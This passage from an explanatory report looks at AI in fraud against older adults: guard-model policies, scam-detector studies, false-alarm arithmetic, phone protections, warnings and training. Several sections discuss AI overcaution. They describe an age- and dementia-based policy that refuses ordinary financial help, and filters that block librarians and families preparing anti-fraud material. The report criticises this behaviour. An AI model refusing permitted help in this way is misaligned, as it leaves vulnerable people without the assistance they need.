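If the chatbot wrongly suspects a scam, adding a sentence of caution does little harm, but refusing could leave someone without help they need. A refusal could also leave the 75-year-old with the virus warning unprotected, because the man on the phone would explain how to open the program himself. She needs an answer such as "Microsoft doesn't ring people about viruses. Hang up, and don't let him connect."

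### What it costs to guess a user's age

The second guard model in GrandGuard follows a written policy that applies stricter rules when a request concerns someone aged 65 or over, or mentions signs of age such as retirement, poor mobility or memory problems. These signs are unreliable. A 40-year-old with multiple sclerosis may use a walking frame, and a 75-year-old asking about a bank transfer may not mention her age. The researchers chose risky requests that contained a clue to age, so their test can't show how often the guard would apply the wrong rules in ordinary chats.

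There is little reason to guess whether a user is old or forgetful when warning about scams. Letting a stranger take control of a computer is dangerous at any age. If the warning depends on the stranger, the remote access or the request for money, it can also reach older people whose messages give no hint of their age. A company that stored its guesses about who was old and forgetful would also create a list that scammers would want to steal.

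The policy is strictest with people whom the text describes as having dementia or confusion. It classes all their requests that involve making a financial, medical or legal decision as unsafe, unless they only want information. Someone with early memory loss who can still manage small payments might struggle to get help with the gas bill. Fan and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend treating age as one clue among several, avoiding patronising language, and offering safer alternatives instead of blanket refusals.

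### The honest requests a refusal blocks

Strict filters can also hinder people trying to prevent fraud. A librarian running a class on scams needs a realistic phishing email to show the group. A daughter may want to show her father what a fake benefits notice looks like before he receives one. The researchers who staged the government scam in Chicago had to write convincing messages from an agency that didn't exist.

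Many people paste a suspicious message into a chatbot to ask whether it is genuine. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers were using it to run them. For every scam operation in its report, the company also found cases where ChatGPT had helped someone recognise the same scam. The estimate is OpenAI's own and probably rough, but it suggests that a filter blocking anything that resembled a scam would turn away more potential victims than scammers.

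Anthropic's very low rate of refusing harmless requests suggests that developers can largely avoid this problem, although the pooled figure may include few requests about fraud. A model could also adapt its answer to the stated purpose. For the librarian, it could write an email from an invented bank, leave out any working link and label each warning sign. A scammer could delete the labels, but would gain little that ordinary spam doesn't already offer.

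## Automatic detection of scam calls and messages

A scam detector can work whether the scammer used a leading chatbot, a private model or no AI at all, so it can catch many of the scams that refusals and bans miss. The best recent systems flag nearly every scam conversation in tests. But genuine calls and chats vastly outnumber scams, so most of a detector's alarms would be false even if it rarely made mistakes. It therefore has to check mainly the riskier calls, or wait for strong evidence before it interrupts.

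### What a detector reads and where it runs

Detectors produce a score, a label such as "Likely scam", a written reason, or some combination of these. The developer chooses the score at which the detector raises an alarm, and so sets its response bias. The person can check a written reason, even if it isn't what produced the score.

The evidence available to a detector depends on where it runs.

| Where it runs | What it can usually read | What it usually can't see |
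|---|---|---|
| Phone | Caller's number, contact list, sound and words of the call | Conversations on other devices |
| Phone network | Numbers and calling patterns across many customers | What the callers say |
| Chat service | Messages and the sender's other activity | Anything after the chat moves to another app |
| Bank | The payment, the recipient and the customer's past spending | The conversation that led to the payment |

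Phone networks can also authenticate callers. In the United States, they use a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that indicates how confident it is that the caller may use the number shown. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. This makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but a scammer who rents a number legitimately can still get a valid signature, because the system doesn't check the purpose of the call.

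A phone can also compare a call with its owner's contact list. Sharma (2026) describes one such feature, Fake call detection, in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*. It looks for scammers impersonating people in the owner's contacts and has flagged more than one million suspected fakes since June. That figure reflects how widely people use the feature but doesn't measure its accuracy. The feature also can't help when a scammer posing as a granddaughter claims to be calling from a police station's phone, because the owner then expects an unfamiliar number.

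### Why long scams escape message-by-message checks

The tests of content filters showed that each message in a romance-baiting scam can look harmless on its own. Messages that are suspicious together, such as a story about an uncle who trades gold and a suggestion to switch apps, may be separated by hundreds of others.

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, tested detectors on 83 real romance-scam conversations, cut off before the victim paid or the scammer confessed. A detector that evaluated each message separately flagged only about 7% of the conversations, after more than 300 messages on average. A second detector, which evaluated only the last six messages together, flagged 48%.

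Reading the whole conversation at every check solves the memory problem but quickly becomes expensive. If a detector rereads everything after every third message, the total number of messages it reads in a conversation of n messages is:

3 + 6 + 9 + … + n = n(n + 3) / 6

A chat of 30 messages requires 165 readings, while one of 300 messages requires 15,150, about 92 times as many.

Adnan and colleagues' system keeps a running summary of the conversation. After the first three messages, a part called the "investigator" writes the summary, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and sets a threat level. It then updates the summary every five messages when it detects no threat and every two when the threat is high. Another part uses the summary and the most recent messages to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam. Separate parts check links, phone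 numbers and email addresses against the claimed company's real ones, and write short advice for the user.

For the romance scams, the researchers estimated that this approach would process about 94,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per conversation, compared with 2.1 million for rereading everything. For short chats, it used more tokens than rereading because the summary was longer than the messages it replaced.

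### How accurate the summary system was

The system flagged all 83 romance scams, typically at the sixth message of conversations with a median length of 469 messages, which would leave plenty of time to warn someone. But the collection contained no genuine relationships, so the test did not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every chat at its sixth message would also have caught all 83 scams.

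A second test, by Adnan and colleagues, did include legitimate conversations, 150 of them alongside 128 scams. The scams covered eight types; 110 were real and ChatGPT wrote 18. The real ones came from public scam reports, archives and forums where people deliberately waste scammers' time, so some of the apparent victims were only pretending. Of the legitimate conversations, 135 came from existing collections of human dialogue, and the researchers wrote the other 15 to look like scams but end innocently.

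The system caught 126 of the 128 scams (98.4%), including 108 of the 110 real ones. The two it missed ended before the scammer asked for anything. It wrongly flagged four of the genuine conversations (2.7%, 95% confidence interval 1.0% to 6.7%). Unaided people did much worse in a separate study of 100 participants, none aged 65 or over. They recognised 74% of scam conversations and 50% of genuine ones, with "not sure" counted as wrong.

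According to the paper's error analysis, the false alarms behind the 2.7% came from genuine conversations written to look like scams. If so, the system wrongly flagged four of those 15 and none of the 135 ordinary ones. In a further test on 76 invented conversations that opened like scams but turned out to be innocent, it wrongly flagged five (6.6%, with an interval from 2.8% to 14.5%). The five included two of the ten wrong-number chats and one of the nine family requests for help.

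The summary did not clearly improve accuracy on these shorter conversations. When the same model read each full transcript once, it missed four scams instead of two but raised two false alarms instead of four. However, it gave a verdict only after the conversation had ended.

None of the 150 genuine conversations had more than 32 messages, so the test can't show how the system would treat a friendship that lasts for years. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector had a 1% chance of a false alarm at every check, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks would be 18%. Real errors probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that figure, but a lonely person with one long, genuine online friendship could still get repeated warnings about it.

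### A smaller model trained on invented scams

The main model in Adnan and colleagues' system has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone. In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried models with roughly one to four billion. They had ChatGPT write 640 dialogues in which someone talks to an older adult about investments, charities or tech support, in matching fraudulent and legitimate versions. Another AI model gave each stage of each dialogue a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers checked a sample. They then trained the small models to update the score after each exchange, using 600 dialogues for training and 40 for testing.

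The best model, based on Llama 3.2, differed from the labelled score by an average of 1.56 points. It was within one point in 24 of 40 test cases, but in five it was off by at least five points, enough to turn "safe" into "high risk". A model based on Phi-4 tended to score harmless conversations too high, sometimes at 8 or 9. Another produced so many unusable answers that the researchers could not score it.

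These results are much weaker evidence than Adnan and colleagues' results on real scams. Every dialogue was synthetic and had at most eight exchanges, and the "correct" scores came from another model. The average error does not show how often the models would raise false alarms, because Ghafariasl and colleagues did not test a cut-off for warning the user. Neither project showed that a detector works for older adults in practice. The small models had no human users, and only two of the 145 people in Adnan and colleagues' user studies were 65 or over.

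### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95% of scam calls and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If one call in 1,000 is a scam, 100,000 calls include 100 scams and 99,900 genuine calls. The detector flags 95 of the scams and 999 of the genuine calls, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alerts are correct.

If one call in 20 is a scam, the same detector flags 4,750 of 5,000 scam calls and 950 of 95,000 genuine ones, so about 83% of its alerts are correct.

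The table uses Bayes' rule, as we did earlier for the vulnerability scale. It covers the example and Adnan and colleagues' two false-alarm rates, and assumes the system would catch 98.4% of scams in everyday use.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are right, 1 scam in 1,000 | Alerts that are right, 1 scam in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1% | 8.7% | 83% |
| Adnan and colleagues, mostly ordinary chats | 2.7% | 3.6% | 66% |
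| Adnan and colleagues, genuine chats that resemble scams | 6.6% | 1.5% | 44% |

For a person who gets five calls a day, the example detector would raise about 18 false alarms a year and catch one or two scams. It would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alerts to be right when one call in 1,000 is a scam. A test with 150 genuine conversations is far too small to establish a rate that low.

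A detector can raise the share of scams among the calls it checks by ignoring calls that are very unlikely to be scams, such as those from people the phone's owner knows. But the remaining genuine calls, from strangers, recruiters and banks, are harder to distinguish from scams. The 44% in the table may therefore be a better guide than the 66% to a detector's performance on these calls. Ignoring known contacts can also miss romance-baiting scams, because the victim has probably saved the scammer's number.

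A detector can also make its alerts more accurate by waiting for more evidence. In the first example, there is about one scam for every 10.5 genuine calls among those flagged. Suppose the caller then says a courier will collect cash, and that this is 100 times as common in flagged scams as in flagged genuine calls. There would then be about 9.5 scams for every genuine call, so an alert at that point would be right about 90% of the time. The factor of 100 is an assumption, but few genuine callers send a courier for cash.

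Waiting too long to warn someone is dangerous because they may be convinced by then. A detector could first show a quiet note, such as "This number isn't in your contacts", which is true even if the call is genuine. It could interrupt with sound when the caller asks for money, secrecy, a password or control of the computer. Even an alert with a 9% chance of being right is worth a minute's pause before someone hands over $9,000, but it doesn't justify ending a call that could be from a hospital. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Android phones now end some calls automatically. Ending a call needs much stronger evidence than showing a warning does.

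### Detecting synthetic speech

Some detectors look for signs that a machine produced the voice, rather than analyzing the words. According to the survey by Sun and colleagues, they examine either traces in the sound, such as the faint patterns left by a vocoder, or details of pronunciation and rhythm. Compression and background noise can hide the sound traces, while analyzing pronunciation works poorly on short or noisy clips. A scam call that imitates a crying granddaughter may be compressed, noisy and short.

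Detectors of fake voices can score very well in the laboratory, but unfamiliar voice generators can defeat them. The detector that outperformed human listeners in Müller and Choong's game classified at least 84% of clips correctly for every family of voice generator. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight existing detectors on ten voice generators, most of them released in 2025. They reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the cut-off where a detector misses the same percentage of fake voices as it wrongly flags of real ones. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

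The best of the eight detectors had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or more. No detector got below 41% on fakes made with the voice-conversion system Seed-VC. Saving the fake clips as MP3 files raised the best detector's rate from 27% to 48%, while adding white noise lowered it to about 17%. However, Sharma and Wang altered only the fakes, so the detector may have been responding partly to the noise itself. On a real call, the phone line affects both genuine and fake voices.

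Even simple detectors make more errors on phone-quality audio. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, found that the equal error rate of a detector using 36 acoustic features rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the audio had passed through unfamiliar codecs, the software that compresses speech for transmission. The rate for a version using only the four most robust features rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but mainly because it started out higher.

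Some newer codecs rebuild speech with a neural network, as voice generators do. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that these codecs make detection sharply worse, even for otherwise robust systems. A detector might misclassify a real grandson's voice as synthetic on a call that uses one of them.

Training fake-voice detectors on realistic calls improves their accuracy. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, a Microsoft study, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people role-play honest and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using cloning tools of their choice. With false alarms set at 1%, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88% of fake voices fed directly into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. Adding phone recordings to the training data improved results more than using a larger model.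 A detector with only 3.6 million parameters caught 89% of the directly fed voices, so detection may be practical on phones with limited computing power. But the scenario was a criminal ringing a bank, and a call to a grandparent may involve different phones, more emotion and less speech.

Few public results of this kind exist yet. *Podonos*, a benchmark for these detectors, includes phone-quality versions of its 4,524 clips. No results for those versions had appeared when *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's detector, came out.

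Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would be a poor scam detector. Suppose 100 of 100,000 calls are scams and 20 of those use a synthetic voice, while 2,000 genuine calls, such as pharmacy reminders, also use one. The detector would flag 2,020 calls, only 20 of them scams, and miss the 80 scams with human callers. It would also flag every call from someone who speaks through a text-to-speech device after losing their voice. A synthetic voice is strong evidence of fraud when the caller claims to be a granddaughter, but not when the call is openly an automated reminder. A scam detector should therefore consider both the voice and what the caller claims.

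### What phones already offer

Google's Scam Detection is the most fully documented system of this kind. *Use Scam Detection* says it analyses calls on the phone itself, without storing the audio or a transcript or sending them to Google. If a scam seems likely, the phone shows a notification, makes a sound and vibrates, and the user can end the call or tap "Not a scam". The page warns that the feature is "not 100% accurate" but gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

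Call detection is off by default, so it protects only people who know about it and turn it on, or have someone do it for them. Sharma reports that it is available on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung Galaxy phones in four countries. It does not cover landlines. Newer Pixels use a larger model called Gemini Nano, which outperformed the smaller models on older phones in a trial described in Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*.

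According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, call detection runs only on calls the phone has already identified as potential scams, and never on calls with contacts. This should reduce false alarms for the reasons given above. The same post describes a message detector, for recent high-end phones, that looks for patterns typical of job-offer scams and romance-baiting. Google turns on chat message detection by default on Pixel phones.

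Other protections work without determining whether a call is a scam. During calls with unknown contacts, Android stops users from turning off its malware scanner, Play Protect, or turning on accessibility services, which can give an app wide control of the phone. In December 2026, Google added developer options to the blocked settings. These blocks are well suited to tech-support scams. They will occasionally inconvenience someone whose real technician calls from an unfamiliar number, but few people need to change such settings during a call with a stranger.

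Another feature, Call Screen, questions unknown callers before the phone's owner answers. On the newest Pixels in the United States, it can now ask follow-up questions when a caller is vague, and it shows the answers as text. The owner can then judge the caller's story before hearing a frightened voice, although a prepared scammer can still answer the questions.

The outside tests have links to Google. Leviathan Security Group's *October 2025 Mobile Platform Security & Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), which Google commissioned, examined the fraud protections on four phones over a month. Google reports that Android phones, led by its own Pixel 10 Pro, offered the strongest default protection. Omdia's *Mobile Device Security Scorecard* (2026), which Google hosts, gave the Pixel 75% for protection against scams and phishing and the iPhone 17 Pro Max 25%. Every phone Omdia tested missed some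 phishing attempts. These scores help buyers compare phones, but they don't measure how many older adults would avoid a loss or how many genuine calls a phone would interrupt.

### Privacy, adaptation and identical wording

Continuous monitoring of private calls is a serious intrusion, even when its purpose is protection. Running the detector on the phone means conversations don't have to be sent to a company, but it limits the size of the model. *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google's message protection now includes an optional cloud analysis mode. That could allow a more capable model, but some message data would leave the phone. An older person should be able to choose between on-device and cloud analysis without losing the basic protection.

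Google's call detector beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes so that participants know it is on, since the other person on the call has a claim to privacy too. But a scammer hears the beep as well, and can say it is interference and talk the person through turning the detector off with a few taps on the call screen. Google's Advanced Protection, a stricter package of phone security settings, has a similar weakness. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) describes a new button that pauses Advanced Protection for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically. The automatic restart is useful, but a family-emergency scam can be over well before then. A better design might make people wait before they can turn off protection during a call from an unknown number.

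Scammers can also buy a phone that has the detector, or download the same open-weight model, and revise a script until it is no longer flagged. Tests on old scams don't measure how well a detector handles scripts revised this way. Adnan and colleagues' system caught all 18 scams written by ChatGPT, but nobody had used its results to revise them. A company that runs a detector on its own servers can at least look for accounts that submit many versions of one script. If the detector runs on a phone, a scammer can test scripts privately as often as they like.

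A scammer can replace "gift card" with a euphemism but still needs the victim to pay, and dropping the urgency or secrecy gives the victim more time to check. Detectors that look for demands for payment, urgency or secrecy should therefore be harder to evade by rewording than those that look for particular phrases.

Honest and fraudulent requests can also use exactly the same words. When they do, a detector that reads only the text cannot tell them apart, and neither can a model asked to write the message. A detector on the phone can check other evidence, such as whether the number belongs to the bank. When Adnan and colleagues removed the part of their system that checks contact details, it still caught 98.4% of the scams, but the number of genuine conversations it wrongly flagged rose from four to ten out of 150.

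When a caller says a grandson is in jail, a scam detector may have no record to check the claim against. The number could belong to a real police station or to a scammer's prepaid phone, and a real grandson might sound just as upset and embarrassed as an impostor. A "Scam detected" warning would therefore overstate the evidence. An accurate warning could be, "This caller wants bail money in cash. Ring your grandson on his own number before you pay."

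## Warnings, second opinions and training

A warning protects someone only if they believe it and act on it. In experiments, alerts and short lessons often make people more suspicious, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell scams from genuine messages. Most of the experiments recorded questionnaire answers rather than whether people lost money.

### One alert or guidance throughout a call

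*SCRIPTMIND* used a simulated prosecutor's call to test how much warning people need. The participants were 90 adults in South Korea, split into three groups of 30. All were aged 20 to 59, so the results may not apply to older adults. After each of the call's five stages, participants rated the caller from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "not sure" and higher numbers meant "scammer".

One group got no alerts. A second group saw a single alert in the fourth stage, when the caller asked about bank accounts. The third group got guidance at every stage. This guidance consisted of a prediction of what the caller would say next, a message that this was a scam call, the police logo and an alert tone. The table shows each group's average suspicion.

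| Stage of the call | No alert | One alert, at stage 4 | Guidance at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Caller describes a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| 2. Caller links the person to the crime | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| 3. Caller sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| 4. Caller asks about bank accounts | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| 5. Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

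The researchers found no significant difference between one alert and none, and concluded that a single alert raises awareness only temporarily. Continuing guidance raised suspicion, and the groups differed significantly in the last two stages (p = 0.039 and 0.024).

The conclusion about single alerts is doubtful, because the alert came in the fourth stage and couldn't have affected the first three ratings. In the final stage, people who had seen one alert were almost as suspicious as those with continuing guidance, and much more suspicious than those with no alert. A simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between one alert and none at that stage. The experiment suggests that either kind of warning helps once the caller has asked about money, but it can't show which is better.

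Guidance might help more earlier in the call. In the second and third stages, the group receiving it was more suspicious than the others, but those differences could be due to chance. Suspicion also fell in every group when the caller began to arrange a recorded interview. Even people with an on-screen warning that the call was a scam averaged only 4.63, not far above "not sure". Official-sounding procedure seems to reassure people, which is a reason to repeat a warning when the caller changes approach.

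All the participants knew beforehand that the call might be a scam, and they risked nothing by rating a recording. Suspicion alone may not make people hang up, just as it rarely stopped people from logging in to Gavett and colleagues' fake websites.

### Predicting the scammer's next message

Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, also tried showing people what a scammer would say next, but in text chats. For example, when a recruiter offers someone a job, an AI system might privately warn that person that the recruiter will ask for a fee. If the next message asks for $300 to process the application, the person has already been warned. If the recruiter is genuine, the predicted request should seem out of place. Tan and colleagues expect this to work because people who trust someone at first tend to interpret later messages to fit that belief, and a correct prediction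 gives them a reason to reconsider.

In one study, 78 volunteers judged eight conversations, four of which were scams. For 42 of the volunteers, each conversation came with a predicted reply and a score for how likely it was to be a scam. This group judged 95.2% of the conversations correctly, compared with 89.6% for the 36 volunteers without this help. They recognised more of the scams (97.0% against 88.2%) and slightly more of the genuine conversations (93.5% against 91.0%), so they weren't just being more cautious.

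However, the researchers set the scores by hand, knowing the right answers, and wrote the predictions by rewording what the scammer actually said next. Anyone who followed the score would have got everything right. The experiment shows that people mostly accept correct help, but it didn't test how they respond to a system that makes mistakes. It also can't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the score.

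Most of the benefit came from one conversation, a fake job offer. Only 64% of people without help recognised it as a scam, compared with 95% of those with help. The other three scams were so easy that at least 94% of people recognised them without help. Retired people may not see many job offers, and the study did not report separate detection rates for people over 60.

Participants who recognised more of the scams were more likely to find the predictions useful. Tan and colleagues emphasise that the people most at risk seem least receptive to help. They base this mainly on participants under 25, who did worse on the job scam and rated the predictions as less helpful. But the published standard errors imply that only one person under 25 received help, so the ratings can't support a conclusion about young people. People over 44, the study's oldest group, were somewhat less likely to find the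 predictions useful for a romance scam, but that result was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for education, gender and technical background.

Real predictions would be less reliable than the handwritten ones. In a separate test, Tan and colleagues' small model, trained on scam conversations, wrote replies to 30 conversations from volunteers' own chat logs. The volunteers judged that its replies fitted 14 of the 16 scam conversations, but also four of the 14 ordinary ones. The SCRIPTMIND researchers likewise showed participants only predictions they had selected as accurate. A wrong prediction could do harm if someone expecting a request for gift cards relaxes when the caller asks for a bank transfer instead. A warning about a whole type of request would be safer, such as "If he asks you to send money or keep this secret, hang up."

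### When people stop heeding warnings

Neither experiment could show whether people tire of warnings, because the sessions were short and the alerts were correct. At home, most alerts could be false even with an accurate detector, since scams make up a small share of calls. Someone who has twice hung up on the pharmacy because of a false alert will probably take the third alert less seriously.

The share of scams that warnings stop is roughly the share the detector flags times the share of those alerts that people heed. If a detector flags 95% of scams but raises so many false alarms that users heed only 40% of its alerts, it stops 38% of scams. A detector that flags only 70% but is right often enough that users heed 80% of its alerts stops 56%. These heeding rates are invented, but the example shows why developers should measure how users respond to alerts after weeks of using a detector,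 as well as how many scams it flags.

Quiet notes for milder doubts limit the problem only if they look and sound different from an interruption. If an unfamiliar phone number sets off the same alarm as a demand for $9,000, people will get used to ignoring the alarm for phone numbers and will ignore it for the demand too.

### Reminders to check a chatbot's answer

A warning can also concern the AI system itself. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested this kind of warning on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Each participant saw screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about travel or services and one about poor sleep. Half of them, picked at random, also saw source labels and a short note with the answers. The note warned that the answer might be incomplete or might not suit the reader, and advised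 checking authoritative sources and consulting a professional when appropriate.

People who saw these additions said they were more likely to check the information, averaging 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 for people who did not see them (adjusted difference 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.46). They also rated the chatbot as slightly less trustworthy, but their willingness to follow its advice did not detectably change.

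The researchers also recorded whether participants opened a panel of source information below the questions. In the group with the reminder, 42% did, compared with 27% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, that gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence that people would check in real life, because opening a panel takes one tap while ringing a bank takes several minutes.

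Yu and colleagues report that the additions improved trust calibration, which they measured by subtracting people's intention to check the answer from their intention to rely on it. The experiment did not compare good answers with bad ones, so it did not test whether people rely less on a chatbot when it is wrong. It also used still images and included no scam. Some of the source labels were as vague as "authoritative source A" and did not point to real evidence. Such labels could be dangerous in an anti-fraud assistant because a scammer's chatbot could easily display them too.

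The reminder at least did not make the answers detectably harder to understand or more tiring to read, so a fraud assistant could probably include one with little downside. The reminder would be more useful if it made checking easy, for example with a button that rings the bank's published number.

### Asking a chatbot "is this a scam?"

Many people already use chatbots for a second opinion, but OpenAI's estimate of how often they ask ChatGPT about scams doesn't show how many are potential victims or how many are older. In the University of Michigan poll, only a minority of Americans over 50 had used a chatbot, so an assistant that waits for people to ask won't reach many of them.

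The answers aren't always reliable either. SCRIPTMIND tested general-purpose chatbots on parts of real Korean scam calls and an equal number of conversations in which police officers issued a genuine summons. ChatGPT-4o judged 90% correctly, Gemini 2.0 Flash 70% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 67%. Almost all the mistakes were false alarms. These figures imply that the models wrongly flagged about 20%, 58% and 66% of the police calls, respectively.

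These models are old, and current ones may do much better. The test was also unusually hard, because a genuine summons resembles a call from a fake prosecutor. The models missed almost none of the scams, so nearly all their errors were false alarms, which are less dangerous. A small model trained on similar calls got 98% right, which suggests the general chatbots lacked knowledge of how Korean police and scammers talk. The same problem could affect an American who asks about a call from the tax office.

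Correct answers from a chatbot may not improve people's judgement much. In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues showed the same 78 volunteers another eight conversations, this time giving the helped group a ChatGPT model's verdict and reasons. That group judged 93.5% correctly, compared with 95.1% for the group without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The conversations were so easy that there was little room to improve, so the result is weak evidence against explanations in general. It does show that detailed reasons don't guarantee better decisions. For a fake job offer, the chatbot gave four reasons for suspicion, when the up-front fee alone would have been enough.

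People might respond differently in a live conversation. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, live conversation made chatbots much more persuasive than a one-line message. A chatbot could probably use the same influence to persuade someone to avoid a scam, but it could just as easily talk them out of a justified doubt.

### Missing facts and a wish for reassurance

Someone who asks for a second opinion may leave out the most important fact. A woman might write, "My bank rang about fraud on my card. Do banks do that?" A chatbot that says yes is correct. But if the caller also told her to move her savings to a "safe" account, that answer falsely reassures her. She may not have mentioned the transfer because it seemed like normal bank procedure, or because the caller told her to keep it secret.

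A chatbot should therefore find out what the caller wants before it judges whether the call is a scam. "What has he asked you to do?" is a better question than "Did anything seem suspicious?", because the user can answer it without having recognised the trick. If she doesn't yet know what he wants, the chatbot can tell her which requests should make her hang up, but it should not say that the call seems fine.

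Other people don't want an honest second opinion. A man who has spent months talking to a woman online may ask how to pay the "tax" that will release his investment, and add that he has seen her passport. Tan and colleagues cite a news report about a woman in Singapore who threatened to have bank staff fired when they tried to stop her sending money to a "husband". Someone that committed could easily close the chat and try another chatbot.

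Asking a chatbot about the same scam repeatedly makes a false reassurance more likely. If each answer has a 10% chance of wrongly calling the scam safe, and the errors are independent, someone who asks five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one such answer. Real errors are probably not independent, because a chatbot that recognises a scam once will usually recognise it again, so the true figure may be lower. But people who are looking for permission to go ahead may remember only the answer that called the scam safe.

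Fan and colleagues' test showed that models often respond unsafely to requests that they recognise as risky when asked to judge them. The man with the tax bill hasn't asked whether he is being scammed, so the chatbot has to raise the question itself. It could avoid arguing about whether the woman loves him and suggest something he can check: "A real platform takes fees out of your balance. Before you pay anything, ask the financial regulator whether this company is registered."

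### What a good exchange could look like

Suppose a 78-year-old woman tells an assistant that a man from her bank says her savings are at risk, and asks whether he is genuine. The assistant first asks, "What does he want you to do?" The SCRIPTMIND results support asking this question early. Suspicion rose in all three groups when the caller asked about bank accounts, even in the group that got no alert. People seem to recognise such a request as a warning sign, so just saying it aloud may help her.

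She replies that he wants her to move the money today and not tell anyone. The assistant says, "Your bank won't ask you to move money to keep it safe. Hang up, then ring the number on the back of your card." The evidence on cognitive ageing supports giving a single instruction rather than a list of warning signs, and Mathur and colleagues' results support using polite wording and facts about the current situation. Tan and colleagues' second experiment gives no reason to add a long explanation.

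She hesitates because the caller knew her address and the last four digits of her card. The assistant replies, "Scammers can buy those details. If he says your bank's staff are involved and you mustn't ring them, that's part of the scam." Predicting what the scammer will say raised suspicion in one experiment and improved detection in another. Both experiments used predictions chosen to be accurate, so the assistant should predict common excuses rather than the man's exact words.

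Finally, the assistant offers to dial the bank once she has hung up, and later asks what the bank told her. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a reminder alone may increase her intention to check more than it changes what she does, so it is worth making the call easier. Her answer lets the assistant give the kind of feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed, and admit its mistake if the caller was genuine.

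The evidence for each turn is indirect, and much of it comes from younger people. A trial would need to compare the whole exchange with a simple message such as "Hang up and ring your bank", which is much cheaper and might work just as well.

### Lessons that increase caution

Training could help even when no assistant is available, if it teaches people to tell scams from genuine messages. Alberts and colleagues tested a lesson with 106 university students aged 18 to 34 and 108 older adults aged 54 to 81 from an online research panel. Everyone judged 24 emails before the lesson and 24 new ones afterwards, and half of each set were scams.

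The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group read about common signs of a scam, such as a wrong email address, spelling mistakes, urgency, and requests to click a link or share sensitive information. The second read the same list, typed out the signs from memory, and then had to click on two warning signs in each of three scam emails. The third had no lesson. The table shows the results for older adults.

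| Older adults | Scams recognised, before | Scams recognised, after | Genuine emails recognised, before | Genuine emails recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 71% | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| Reading only | 73% | 80% | 59% | 50% |
| Interactive lesson | 70% | 77% | 56% | 45% |

Both lessons made people more likely to answer "scam", but their ability to tell scams from genuine emails (sensitivity, d') did not detectably change in either age group. Across both age groups, response bias (c), where lower values mean a stronger tendency to answer "scam", fell from −0.16 to −0.52 after the interactive lesson and from −0.19 to −0.40 after the reading. It barely changed in the group without a lesson. Younger adults who took the interactive lesson went from recognising 69% of scams to 85%, but their accuracy on genuine emails fell from 62% to 48%. Younger and older adults did not differ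 reliably in sensitivity or bias.

After the interactive lesson, older adults rejected more than half of the genuine emails. In a batch of 1,000 emails containing 50 scams, someone performing at that level would catch about four more scams than someone without the lesson, but would also reject about 140 more genuine emails.

Alberts and colleagues see the extra caution as useful and compare it to airport security, where missing a dangerous item is far worse than searching a harmless bag. The comparison is fair when checking is easy, as it is for a security officer who can open the bag and find out within minutes. But someone who deletes a genuine fraud alert from the bank may never learn of the mistake. A lesson that makes people warier should therefore also teach them how to check, for example by opening the bank's own app instead of clicking the link.

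The lesson probably failed to improve discernment because genuine emails share many of the signs it taught. A real bank alert can be urgent and contain a link. Spelling mistakes are an even less useful sign because scammers can correct them with a chatbot. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants were somewhat more accurate on emails they considered personally relevant. This may be because people know which companies they deal with and what those companies normally send. An assistant with access to that information could ask, "Do you have an account with this bank?"

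After the interactive lesson, participants were more confident in their answers than people who had received no lesson, but no better at telling genuine emails from scams. The more confident they were about a genuine email, the more likely they were to be wrong about it. Older adults who only read the list became more confident about genuine emails while their accuracy on them fell from 59% to 50%, although that fall could be due to chance. People who feel more expert after training may be less willing to ask for a second opinion, so evaluations of training should measure whether they still ask for one.

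### Learning to spot a liar

Scams by phone or video depend on a convincing performance, so another approach is to teach people to recognise lies. Stanley and Webster (2019), in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, tried this with 148 adults aged 60 to 87. They filmed middle-aged people giving true or false opinions on subjects such as euthanasia and labour unions, and promised the speakers $20 if they convinced the interviewer that every statement was true. Participants judged some of the videos before training and more afterwards.

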